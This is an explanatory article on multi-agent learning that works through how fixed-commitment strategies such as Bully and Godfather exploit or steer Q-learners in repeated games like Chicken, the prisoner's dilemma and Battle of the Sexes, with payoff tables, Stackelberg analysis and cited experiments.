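# Bully strategies and unfair bargains in multi-agent learning

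## Repeated games, learners and fair splits

Multi-agent learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs learning by trial and error while the programs around them are learning too. A player using a bully strategy exploits its partner's learning by making a demand and never changing it. A partner that adapts will sooner or later find that giving in brings more reward than resisting, and from then on the bully collects most of what the two could have shared. The bargain can be very uneven even though neither player made a threat in words and the partner only ever moved towards its own highest reward.

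Researchers study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same small decision over and over. Littman and Stone, in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2001), became interested in the subject through the US government's auctions of radio spectrum. The law treats talk among bidders about who gets what as collusion, so they can bargain only through their bids. A game with two players and two actions each is a simplified version of this problem.

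### Chicken

Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can yield or go straight. The table gives the payoffs in Littman and Stone's version, with Row's payoff first in each cell and Column's second.

| | Column yields | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Row goes straight** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the action that earns it the most, given what the other player does. In Chicken, the best response is always the opposite of the other player's action. Against a driver who yields, going straight earns 3.5 and yielding earns 3. Against a driver who goes straight, yielding earns 1.5 and going straight earns 1. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Chicken has two equilibria without randomisation, and in each, one driver yields and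 the other goes straight. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a fair coin, so they crash a quarter of the time and average 2.25 each. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium of the single round, since either driver could gain half a point by going straight.

An outcome is Pareto optimal, or efficient, if neither player can do better without the other doing worse. All three outcomes other than the crash are efficient, including the two in which one driver gets 3.5 and the other 1.5.

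A payoff of 1.5 is no more than a player can get without any cooperation. The security level is the average payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. A driver who always yields gets either 3 or 1.5, while a driver who goes straight might get 1. Mixing the two doesn't help. If Row yields with probability $p$, the worst case is a partner who goes straight, and Row then averages $1.5p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 0.5p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. The security level in Chicken is therefore 1.5 for each player. A hostile partner can also hold a player down to 1.5 by going straight every time. Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, point out that the payoff a player can guarantee itself equals the payoff a hostile partner can hold it to in any two-player game of this kind.

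Subtracting 1.5 from every payoff shows what each player gains from dealing with the other:

| Outcome | Payoffs (Row, Column) | Gains over the security levels |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Row goes straight, Column yields | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 0 |
| Both go straight | 1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

So a Column player who yields to an insistent Row gains nothing over what it would have got by assuming the worst about Row, while Row gets 2. Compared with mutual yielding, Row's insistence raises Row's payoff by 0.5, lowers Column's by 1.5 and shrinks the total gain from 3 to 2.

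A lopsided bargain is an outcome in which one player takes nearly all the gain over the two security levels, though a more even efficient outcome was available. Row's 2 out of 2 is lopsided because mutual yielding was available, was efficient, and would have split the gain evenly. If going straight against a yielding partner were the only way to produce any gain, the split would be just as uneven, but it would not be lopsided in this sense because there would be no fairer efficient outcome. "Nearly all" has no sharp cut-off. Comparing the two players' gains also assumes that a point means the same to both, which is harmless in a symmetric game like this one but contentious elsewhere.

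### Two games with different troubles

The best-known game in this literature is the prisoner's dilemma, which Littman and Stone give with these payoffs:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, and it gives both players only their security level of 1, so neither gains. There is little doubt that the players should aim for mutual cooperation, which would give each of them a gain of 2, but it is difficult to reach and maintain. Plain stubbornness also brings no gain. If Row always defects, a best-responding partner defects too, and both get 1.

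Littman and Stone's auction example is a prisoner's dilemma that differs from Chicken in a single payoff. Two bidders each value two licences at $4 apiece. Bidding on a licence starts at $1 and stops at $3, and each bidder bids either on one licence (a different one for each) or on both. An uncontested licence costs $1 and brings a profit of $3. A contested one goes to a random bidder at $3, for an expected profit of $0.50. If each bids on only one licence, each makes $3. If one bids on both and the other on only one, the first makes $3.50 and the other $0.50. If each bids on both, each makes $1. The bidder who settles for one licence against a rival bidding on both gets 0.5, while the driver who yields in Chicken gets 1.5. Fighting back yields 1 in both games, so the bidder fights back and the driver gives way, which is why simple insistence works on partners who lose more by fighting than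 by giving way.

In the game called Battle of the Sexes, or Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use these payoffs:

| | Column picks Bach | Column picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

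Both matching outcomes in this game are efficient equilibria, so neither player gains by deviating alone, but the players rank them differently. Stastny and colleagues call a game a bargaining problem if it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players' preferences conflict. They criticize work on cooperation between learning agents for mostly using games like the prisoner's dilemma, which have one obvious cooperative outcome and so leave nothing to bargain over.

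Insistence also works in Battle of the Sexes, because a player whose partner always chooses Bach does best to choose Bach too. But it does less damage, because the player who gives way still does better than with no deal. Each player can guarantee an average of 1.2, their security level, by randomly choosing their favourite concert two times in five, so the outcome with payoffs 3 and 2 leaves gains of 1.8 and 0.8. In a repeated game, the players can also easily fix the unequal split by taking turns, which gives each an average of 2.5. *Learning With Repeated-Game Strategies* (Ioannou and Romero, 2014) describes a cooperative pair of strategies that does this in computer simulations.

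Chicken has both problems. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each player is tempted to leave an even outcome. As in Battle of the Sexes, there are two rival equilibria, and each player prefers a different one. Taking turns in Chicken also averages 2.5, which is less than the 3 each player gets when both always yield.

### What threats can hold in place

In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history of play, rather than a single action, which makes threats possible. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, illustrate this with grim trigger, a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma in which a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever.

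The threat deters defection only if the players care enough about the future. The discount factor $\delta$ is the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one. It can also stand for the chance that another round follows. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* notes that the players can then expect $1/(1-\delta)$ rounds in all. With the payoffs above, cooperating forever is worth $3/(1-\delta)$. Defecting against grim trigger brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, totalling $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is at least as good when $\delta \geq 1/2$, which means the players can expect two rounds or more.

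The same sum for Chicken is more favourable still. Suppose both drivers yield, and each will go straight forever if the other breaks the arrangement. A driver who breaks it gets 3.5 once and at most 1.5 thereafter, so keeping to it is worthwhile once

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 3.5 + \frac{1.5\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which works out to $\delta \geq 1/4$. The punishment even pays the punisher, who collects 3.5 a round as soon as the offender starts yielding.

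Patient players can sustain the fair outcome in Chicken, but they can also sustain almost any other outcome. According to the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it, sufficiently patient players can achieve, in some equilibrium of the repeated game, any pair of average payoffs that a pattern of play can produce and that gives each player more than its security level. In this equilibrium, the players follow the pattern, and each threatens to hold the other down to its security level if the other departs from it.

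In a five-round cycle of Chicken, suppose Row goes straight and Column yields in four rounds, and both yield in the fifth. Row averages 3.4 and Column 1.8, for gains of 1.9 and 0.3, so Row takes about 86% of the total gain. If Column departs from the cycle, Row goes straight forever and Column gets at most 1.5 a round, so a patient Column does better by accepting the cycle. The theorem applies equally to this cycle and to mutual yielding, and the threat that enforces Row's demand could also have enforced the even split.

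The players must then choose which of the many equilibria to play, which Conitzer and Oesterheld call the equilibrium selection problem. They warn that each player may choose its part in an equilibrium that is slightly better for itself than for the other, and that the resulting combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. In Chicken, for example, if each driver picks the equilibrium in which the other yields, both end up with 1, which is less than either could have guaranteed alone.

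The folk theorem is still useful to designers. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, turned it into an efficient method for computing equilibria backed by threats. Munoz de Cote and Littman extended the approach to games whose situation changes from move to move. Their algorithm aims for the efficient outcome that makes the smaller of the two players' gains as large as possible, which in Chicken is mutual yielding. They chose this target because they wanted a fair result, and they say a case can be made for other targets. The target is not part of the folk theorem, and nothing in the theorem requires a partner to accept it.

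### Followers and leaders

The players so far have known the payoff table and reasoned about it. A learning program usually starts without the table and has to work from experience. The standard example is Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate $Q(x, i)$ of how well things go after the learner takes action $i$ in situation $x$ and then plays as well as it can. The situation might be the recent history of play, or there might be only one, in which case the learner has an estimate for each action and no memory of past moves. After each round the learner updates the estimate for the action it took:

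$$Q(x,i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,i) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{i'} Q(y,i')\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the payoff just received, $y$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far one new experience shifts the old estimate. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random. Without this exploration, it might never find out that an action with a low estimate is actually better.

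A partner who yields unconditionally in Chicken teaches a Q-learner to take advantage of it. Suppose the learner is memoryless and ignores the future ($\gamma = 0$), and that $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.1, the values Littman and Stone used. Its estimates start at 3 for yielding, which is correct, and 2 for going straight, which is too low. At first it goes straight only when it explores and happens to draw that action, about one round in twenty. The first time, it receives 3.5, and its estimate for going straight rises to $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 2.15$. After eleven such tries, or some 220 rounds, that estimate passes 3, and from then on the learner normally goes straight.

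Littman and Stone call learners of this sort followers. A follower adapts to its partner as if its own behaviour had no effect on the partner. That assumption is true if the partner never changes, and Q-learning is then guaranteed to find the best response. When the partner is also learning, each learner's experience goes out of date as the other adapts, so the assumption is false.

Two followers in Chicken can arrive at a lopsided outcome without either aiming for it. In Hutter (2020), *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, two naive learners end with one always going straight and the other always yielding. Littman and Stone found much the same with pairs of memoryless Q-learners. Over 100 runs of 30,000 rounds, the average payoff late in the run was 2.45, close to the midpoint of the lopsided outcome's two payoffs, 1.5 and 3.5, and it varied widely because chance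 decided which learner got the better one. Pairs that could condition on their own previous action did better, averaging 2.87 with very little variation. Littman and Stone's preliminary look suggested that both learners in these pairs yielded for a while, then one tried going straight and gained until the other readjusted, and then both went back to yielding.

Learners with longer memories can still settle on unfair splits. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the folk theorem for Q-learners that condition on a limited stretch of past play. Take any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than the level to which an opponent can hold them (again 1.5 in Chicken). If the players are patient enough and have long enough memories, some equilibrium comes as close to those payoffs as one likes, and learners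 whose estimates start near enough to it will, with high probability, stay there. Learners can therefore stay at the five-round cycle that gives Row 86% of the gain, as well as at mutual yielding. The paper leaves open how large the region around each equilibrium is, so the result does not show how often learners end up at the unfair ones.

A leader is a strategy chosen for the payoff it is expected to earn once its partner has adapted to it, whereas a follower plays the action that earns the most against its partner's present behaviour. *Non-myopic learning in repeated stochastic games* (2014) credits Littman and Stone with first identifying leaders and followers as types of strategy for repeated games. A leader may follow a rule that rewards and punishes, or it may repeat a single action forever, as the strategy Littman and Stone named Bully does. Not all leaders are greedy, and some steer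 a follower to mutual yielding. Leading only works against a follower, however, and two leaders that each wait for the other to adapt can go on crashing indefinitely.

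## The Bully strategy and why it beats a learner that best-responds

Bully makes one calculation before the game starts and then plays the same action in every round. It keeps no record of what has happened and never randomises. Littman and Stone define the action as

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\, M_1(i, j_i^*), \qquad \text{where } j_i^* = \arg\max_j\, M_2(i, j).$$

Here $M_1(i,j)$ and $M_2(i,j)$ are the payoffs to Bully and its partner when Bully plays action $i$ and the partner plays $j$. "Arg max" means the choice that maximizes the expression after it. To find $i^*$, Bully works out which reply to each of its actions maximizes the partner's payoff. It then chooses the action that gives Bully itself the highest payoff, given that reply.

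In Chicken, the best reply is always the opposite action, so Bully would get 1.5 by yielding and 3.5 by going straight. It therefore always goes straight. Bully does not consider mutual yielding, because the best reply to a driver who yields is to go straight.

Bully uses the partner's payoffs only to predict the reply. It would make the same choice if the partner got 1.01 instead of 1.5 for giving way, since 1.01 is still better than a crash. An uneven split is therefore possible, though it isn't the strategy's goal.

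### How a Q-learner comes to give way

Take the memoryless Q-learner of the previous section, but let it care about the future, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its estimates now stand for a stream of payoffs. If it yields to Bully forever, it gets

$$1.5 + 0.9 \times 1.5 + 0.9^2 \times 1.5 + \dots = \frac{1.5}{1-0.9} = 15.$$

If the learner holds out for one round and yields from then on, it gets $1 + 0.9 \times 15 = 14.5$. Its estimates settle at 15 for yielding and 14.5 for holding out, so it yields. The gap of 0.5 is the same as in a single round, because nothing the learner does now changes what Bully does next. For the same reason, neither patience nor a longer memory would help the learner.

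The learner can take a while to settle on yielding. Suppose it has spent a long time with a partner who always yields, so that it estimates the value of going straight at 35 and of yielding at 34.5, and Bully then replaces that partner. With a learning rate of 0.1, each crash moves the estimate for going straight a hundredth of the way towards 10, the value of crashing forever. After three crashes this estimate is the lower of the two, and the learner tries yielding. Yielding also pays less than its estimate, so the learner switches back and forth while both estimates fall. The estimate for yielding stops falling at 15, but the one for going straight drops below 15 after about 160 crashes. From then on the learner goes straight only when it explores.

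Those crashes also hurt Bully, which scores 2 points less in each one than it would if both players yielded. It scores only 0.5 more in each round where the partner yields, so it needs four such rounds to make up for one crash. With this partner, it comes out ahead of mutual yielding somewhere past round 800. In a 100-round game, Bully would have done better to yield if its partner was willing to yield too.

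The Q-learner earns as much as anyone could against a partner that really will go straight forever. Its weakness is that its way of learning gives the partner a reason to play Bully.

### The 2001 experiment

Littman and Stone tested Bully in the same experiment as the pairs of Q-learners in the previous section. Bully played against the memoryless learner and against the one that conditions on its own previous action. They averaged payoffs over the last 5,000 of the 30,000 rounds and used a discount factor of 0.9.

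They used four games in which both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. In Chicken, cooperating means yielding. The games differ in what happens when only one player cooperates.

| Game | Lone cooperator gets | Lone defector gets | Bully's action | Bully's average against a memoryless learner | Averages in pairs of Q-learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | 2 | 0 | cooperate | 2.950 | 2.80 |
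| Assurance | 0 | 2 | cooperate | 2.850 | 1.43 to 1.93 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 5 | defect | 1.202 | 1.16 to 1.20 |
| Chicken | 1.5 | 3.5 | defect | 3.375 | 2.39 to 2.87 |

Bully's averages against the learner with a memory differ from those in the table by 0.004 at most.

One short sum accounts for Bully's whole column. The learner picks a random action in one round out of ten, and half of these random picks happen to be the action it would have chosen anyway. So it makes a wrong move in 5% of rounds. In Chicken, Bully then averages

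$$0.95 \times 3.5 + 0.05 \times 1 = 3.375,$$

which is the reported figure. The same sum gives 2.95 for Deadlock, 2.85 for Assurance and 1.2 for the prisoner's dilemma. The results also hardly varied between runs, with standard deviations of 0.011 or less. Evidently the learners had settled on the best reply in practically every run, and their exploration was all that kept Bully from its full payoff. The averages leave out the cost of getting there, since they cover only the end of each run.

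Deadlock is a control case in which cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Everyone cooperates, and Bully scores 0.15 more than the pairs of learners because it never explores, not because it leads. Two learners that each explore 10% of the time would average 2.805 even if both had learned the game perfectly.

In Assurance, the players mainly need to match each other. Cooperating is better only if the partner cooperates more than half the time, while defecting is safer because it guarantees at least 1. Pairs of learners did badly. Littman and Stone say that these pairs usually coordinated, with no particular bias between the good outcome and the bad one, but their results suggest that memoryless pairs, at least, reached the bad one more often. Allowing for exploration, a pair averages about 2.8 if it settles on cooperation and about 1.0 if it settles on defection.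 The reported mean of 1.431 and standard deviation of 0.760 are consistent with about a quarter of the runs ending in cooperation and the rest in defection.

Bully removes this uncertainty by cooperating in every round, and the learner eventually finds that cooperating earns it more. Bully averages 2.85. The learner gets 3 in 95% of rounds and 2 when it slips, so it averages 2.95, slightly more than Bully and far more than it would probably have earned with another learner. The name "Bully" doesn't fit here, because Bully plays whatever is best for itself given the learner's reply, and in Assurance that is also best for the learner.

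Bully's insistence achieves least in the prisoner's dilemma, because the partner's best reply is to defect whatever Bully does, so Bully defects too. Its average payoff of 1.2 is almost the same as what pairs of learners get. Everything above 1 comes from the partner's random moves, since Bully gets 5 when the partner cooperates by accident. To get cooperation, a player would have to make its behaviour depend on the partner's, as Littman and Stone's other leader strategy, Godfather, does.

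Chicken is the only game of the four in which Bully gains at its partner's expense. The learner facing it averages about 1.475, a little under its security level of 1.5, because it keeps exploring. The two payoffs total 4.85, about the same as for two memoryless learners, but Bully gets the larger share every time, whereas chance decides which memoryless learner gets it. Both the partner's payoff and the total are lower than when two learners that remember their own last action play each other.

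This evidence covers only four two-action games and one set of learning parameters. But the reason Bully succeeds is easy to state, and later theory applies to many more games and learners.

### The Stackelberg leader

Economists have long known that committing first can be an advantage. In 1934, Heinrich von Stackelberg described two firms that each decide how much to produce. A firm that can fix its output before the other chooses earns more than it would if both chose at once, because its rival has to adapt to a quantity that will not change.

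In the general version, the leader can commit to a mixture of actions, such as going straight with probability 0.6. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) defines a Stackelberg equilibrium as the pair of leader and follower strategies that gives the leader the highest payoff, among pairs in which the follower best-responds to the leader. This payoff is the game's Stackelberg value.

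Littman and Stone call Bully an example of a Stackelberg leader, but it can commit only to a single action. An example from their paper *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games* shows how much this restriction can matter. The leader chooses the row, and its payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 6, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 1 | 2, 5 | 9, 2 |

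The partner's best reply to Top is Right, which gives the leader 6. Its best reply to Bottom is Middle, which gives the leader 2. Bully therefore plays Top and earns 6. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because the leader could get 9 by switching to Bottom while its partner still plays Right. But a learning partner would soon move to Middle, leaving the leader with 2, so Bully stays with Top.

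A strategy called Determined gives up this advantage. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, describe it as listing all Nash equilibria of the single round, picking the one with the highest payoff for itself, and playing its own part forever. In the example every equilibrium gives the leader 2, so Determined gets 2 where Bully gets 6. Determined gets less because it requires its own action to be a best response too. Zawadzki and colleagues note that a variant without this condition, which picks the action that gives it the most when the other player best-responds, would reach an equilibrium of the Stackelberg version of the game. That variant is Littman and Stone's Bully, although Zawadzki and colleagues confusingly also give "bully" as another name for Determined. In Chicken the two strategies behave identically, since going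 straight while the partner yields is an equilibrium and gives either strategy its highest payoff.

A leader that can commit to a mixture does better than either in the example. Suppose it plays Top with probability $p$. The partner then expects $5 - 4p$ from Middle and $2 + p$ from Right, while Left is always worse than Right. Right is a best reply once $p$ reaches 0.6. If the partner plays Right, the leader earns $6p + 9(1-p) = 9 - 3p$, so it wants the lowest $p$ that keeps Right a best reply. At $p = 0.6$ the leader earns 7.2. The partner gets 2.6, its security level in this game, compared with 3 against Bully.

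The same reasoning works in any two-player game. For each reply the partner could make, the leader finds the mixtures to which that reply is a best response and picks the one that gives the leader the highest payoff. It then compares these mixtures across replies and commits to the best. Conitzer and Sandholm studied the difficulty of such calculations in 2006, and *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* credits them with showing that the two-player case is easy if the partner breaks ties in the leader's favor. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a repeated-game player on this idea and called it BullyMixed. If several commitments tie for its highest payoff, BullyMixed chooses the one that is best for the partner, which Littman and Stone's Bully does not do.

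A leader that can commit to a mixed strategy can never do worse than in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, a result that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) takes from von Stengel and Zamir. The leader could always commit to its own part of the equilibrium, to which the partner's part is by definition a best response. Bully lacks this guarantee because it commits to a single action. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a player that always shows heads loses every round to a partner that adapts, whereas it would break even on average by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability.

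Mixing gains a leader nothing extra in Chicken, because the partner starts yielding once the leader goes straight at least half the time, and going straight more often than that only raises the leader's payoff. Bully could demand less, though, by going straight just over half the time. Its partner would still yield, and Bully would average about 3.25 to the partner's 2.25. Going straight every time gives Bully 0.25 more and its partner 0.75 less.

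### From one commitment to many rounds

In von Stackelberg's model, the follower sees the leader's commitment before choosing. Bully doesn't announce its strategy, so its partner has to learn it from experience. For many kinds of learners, repeated play has the same effect as an announcement. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, writes that any reasonable learning algorithm facing a leader with a fixed strategy will learn to best-respond, so both players end up with their Stackelberg payoffs.

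Deng and colleagues prove a version of this for no-regret learners, which in the long run do about as well as the best single action would have done against the other player's moves. Against any such learner, a leader can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value per round by playing one fixed strategy throughout, provided none of the learner's actions is redundant in a technical sense. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) points out that the leader does not need to know which no-regret algorithm the learner uses, and that a player is better off facing such a learner than facing another optimiser like itself.

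Deng and colleagues also show that if the learner has only two actions, the leader cannot average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. Each player in Chicken has two actions, so no strategy would average more than Bully's 3.5 a round against a no-regret learner in the long run.

Q-learning does not come with the same guarantee, and a player that changes its behaviour over time can sometimes get more out of a Q-learner than any repeated commitment would. Littman and Stone suggested that in the prisoner's dilemma, a strategy might first teach a memoryless Q-learner to cooperate, exploit it for several rounds, and then go back to teaching. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) computes such strategies numerically. The player knows the game and the learner's update rule, so it can track the learner's estimates exactly and steer them. In the prisoner's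 dilemma, this gave the player a discounted payoff of 0.2051, compared with 0.1041 when it used Q-learning itself. The frequency of cooperation fell from 95% to 60%, as the player defected while the learner went on cooperating.

The baseline there differs from Littman and Stone's, whose Q-learners mostly defected against each other, so the results are not directly comparable. But both sets of results indicate that Bully does poorly in the prisoner's dilemma because it sticks to one commitment, and that other strategies can do better against a Q-learner. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) gives the general reason. Each action changes the learner's experience and therefore its later responses, so a profitable plan may lead the learner through states it would never reach if the leader repeated one commitment. Such plans require far more information than Bully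 does, including the details of the learning rule.

### What Bully has to know

Bully needs both payoff tables, its own to compare the possible bargains and its partner's to predict the replies. If it has the partner's payoffs wrong, it can insist on something the partner will never accept. The spectrum auction in the previous section differs from Chicken in only one payoff, but a Bully that mistook it for Chicken would bid on both licences, its rival would fight back, and Bully would earn 1 in every round instead of the 3.5 it expected. It would never discover its mistake, because it doesn't look at its results.

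A less rigid leader could learn what it needs by trial. In Chicken, without knowing the partner's payoff table, it could go straight for a few thousand rounds, yield for a few thousand more, and keep whichever action earned the higher payoff once the partner had adjusted. This is harder with mixed strategies, because there are infinitely many to try, and with learners that respond to the whole history of play, because each new trial has to outweigh all the earlier ones. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) cites a proof that a leader who doesn't know such a learner's payoffs needs exponential time to approximate the Stackelberg equilibrium. It aims instead for a weaker, local version of that equilibrium. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) shows that in some games a leader that has to learn the payoffs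 during play can get little more than half the single-round Stackelberg value.

A strategic follower could add to those difficulties by hiding its payoffs, acting as though it had different ones. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert and Dawkins, 2025) shows that, averaged over cases, a leader facing a fully strategic follower of unknown type can still do better by learning during repeated play. This contrasts with a well-known result about pricing, which suggests that the leader learns nothing useful from such a follower.

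If two replies give the partner the same payoff, Bully can't tell from the formula which one the partner will choose, even when it has the payoffs right. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* distinguishes an optimistic rule, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, from a pessimistic one, in which it breaks them against the leader. Littman and Stone use the pessimistic rule, advising Bully to assume the reply that gives it the lower payoff. The usual "strong" Stackelberg equilibrium and BullyMixed both use the optimistic rule. In the example above, a leader that plays Top exactly 60% of the time earns 7.2 if the partner picks Right and 2 if it picks Middle.

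A leader that can mix its actions can avoid this problem by moving slightly away from the tie. For instance, playing Top 61% of the time makes Right strictly better for the partner and lowers the leader's payoff by only 0.03. Deng and colleagues use this step in their proof. A real Q-learner may need a larger difference between its payoffs, because estimates that move a tenth of the way towards each new payoff are too noisy to detect a difference of a few hundredths. Bully cannot make this adjustment because it doesn't mix its actions.

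Bully depends on a partner that adapts. Against a driver who always goes straight, it earns 1 a round when yielding would have earned 1.5, and another Bully is such a driver. In Powers and Shoham's tests, players with fixed strategies earned little against opponents that also did not adapt, but BullyMixed did well against the learners. The weaker side in Chicken therefore has a reason to appear unable to learn. Littman and Stone note that a player may gain by convincing a leader that it cannot recognise the effects of its own actions well enough to be worth threatening.

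## Demands backed by punishment: Godfather and extortion

Bully achieves nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, but a player can get its partner to cooperate by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. Littman and Stone had spectrum auctions in mind, where bidders can do this through prices. If two bidders have each been leaving certain licences to the other and one breaks the arrangement, the other can bid up the price of the offender's licences. This threat works only if the offender can tell why it is being punished.

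### Godfather

Godfather begins by choosing a targetable pair, which is a pair of actions, one for each player, that gives both players more than their security levels. It plays its half of the pair in the first round and again whenever the partner played the other half in the previous round. If the partner does anything else, Godfather plays whatever holds the partner down to its security level until the partner complies for a single round.

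In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only targetable pair, and Godfather is the same as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. In Chicken, the only targetable pair is mutual yielding. The outcome Bully aims for doesn't qualify because it gives the partner 1.5, which only equals the partner's security level. Godfather punishes the partner by going straight, which hurts both players if the partner goes straight too.

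Littman and Stone ran Godfather against the same two Q-learners as Bully. The table gives each leader's average payoff.

| Game | Godfather, memoryless learner | Godfather, learner that remembers its last action | Bully, either learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | 2.808 | 2.805 | 2.95 |
| Assurance | 1.387 | 2.805 | 2.85 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.383 | 2.947 | 1.20 |
| Chicken | 2.849 | 2.948 | 3.37 |

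In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather and the learner with a memory were the only pair in the experiment to reach the payoff for mutual cooperation. They reached it because the learner estimates that cooperating is worth more than defecting, whatever it did last round. If it cooperated last round, Godfather will cooperate in this one. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever is then worth $3/(1-0.9) = 30$, while defecting once and cooperating from the next round on is worth $5 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 30 = 29.3$. If the learner defected last round, Godfather will defect in this one. Cooperating from now on is then worth 27, while defecting once more before cooperating is worth 25.3.

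Exploration accounts for the missing 0.05. The learner makes a wrong move in 5% of rounds, and Godfather copies each wrong move one round later. Both cooperate in 90.25% of rounds, each defects alone in 4.75%, and both defect in 0.25%. Godfather then averages

$$0.9025 \times 3 + 0.0475 \times 0 + 0.0475 \times 5 + 0.0025 \times 1 = 2.9475,$$

and so does the learner. The same sum gives 2.9475 for Chicken and 2.805 for the other two games, matching the reported figures. Evidently this learner settled on cooperation in practically every run. The sum also shows what a threat costs when there is nothing to deter. In Deadlock, Godfather scores less than Bully because it punishes accidental moves by a learner that would have cooperated anyway.

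The memoryless learner credits each payoff to the action it has just played. Godfather punishes a round late, when the learner may already be playing a different action. Since defecting always earns more within a single round, the learner mostly defects. If the learner had settled on defection in every run, Godfather would have averaged about 1.15. It actually averaged 1.383, with a standard deviation of 0.324, and Littman and Stone take this to mean that Godfather sometimes got the learner to cooperate.

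In Chicken, by contrast, yielding is the best reply to Godfather's punishment, so even a learner without memory goes back to yielding, and Godfather then yields too. The learner still tries going straight every few dozen rounds, as the pairs of Q-learners with memory did, but Godfather averages 2.849 with hardly any variation between runs.

In Chicken, Godfather earns about 0.43 less than Bully, while its partner earns twice as much as it would against Bully. A designer who cared only about the leader's payoff would choose Bully in Chicken and Godfather in the prisoner's dilemma.

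### Unequal targets

Godfather's results are fair in these four games because of the games themselves, rather than the strategy. A targetable pair only has to give both players more than their security levels, and the definition doesn't say which pair to choose if there are several. In Battle of the Sexes, both matching outcomes qualify, so Row can use Godfather to demand Bach every time.

A target can also be a repeating cycle, which allows much more uneven demands. Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 0.6 each, mutual defection pays 0.2 each, and a player who defects alone gets 1 while the other gets 0. Suppose Column always cooperates and Row alternates between cooperating and defecting. Row then averages 0.8 and Column 0.3. Each player's security level is 0.2, so Row gains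 0.6 and Column gains 0.1, which gives Row about 86% of the total gain. Because Column still gains something, the folk theorem implies that Row can hold a patient Column to the cycle by threatening a long enough run of defection.

Crandall nevertheless builds no leader for this cycle, because a partner whose learned best response depends only on the last round can't be made to follow it. One round of punishment is too little. If Row forgave Column after a single cooperative round, as Godfather does, and then cooperated, Column could alternate between defecting for 1 and cooperating for 0. It would average 0.5, well above the 0.3 it gets from the cycle. Alternating would not benefit Column if the target were mutual cooperation, which gives it 0.6. To make alternating unprofitable in the uneven cycle, Row has to keep Column at 0 for at least three rounds after each betrayal, which brings Column's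 average down to 0.25.

A partner that remembers only one round cannot follow a punishment of that length. Suppose Row has just defected and Column has just cooperated. In the normal cycle, Row cooperates next, but during a punishment it may defect again. Column sees the same last round in both cases, so it can't learn that its earlier defection made the difference. Row could punish forever instead, but a learner that explores would soon set off the punishment by accident, leaving both players with 0.2.

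For the prisoner's dilemma, this requirement leaves Crandall's leaders with four targets: mutual cooperation, taking turns to defect, alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and plain mutual defection. Each gives both players the same average payoff. A short memory can therefore protect a partner from some uneven demands, but not from Bully.

### Fixing the ratio of gains

Row can avoid the problem by choosing its moves at random, with probabilities that depend only on the last round. A partner that remembers one round then knows everything Row's next move depends on. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that such a strategy can guarantee Row a fixed multiple of Column's gain, whatever Column does.

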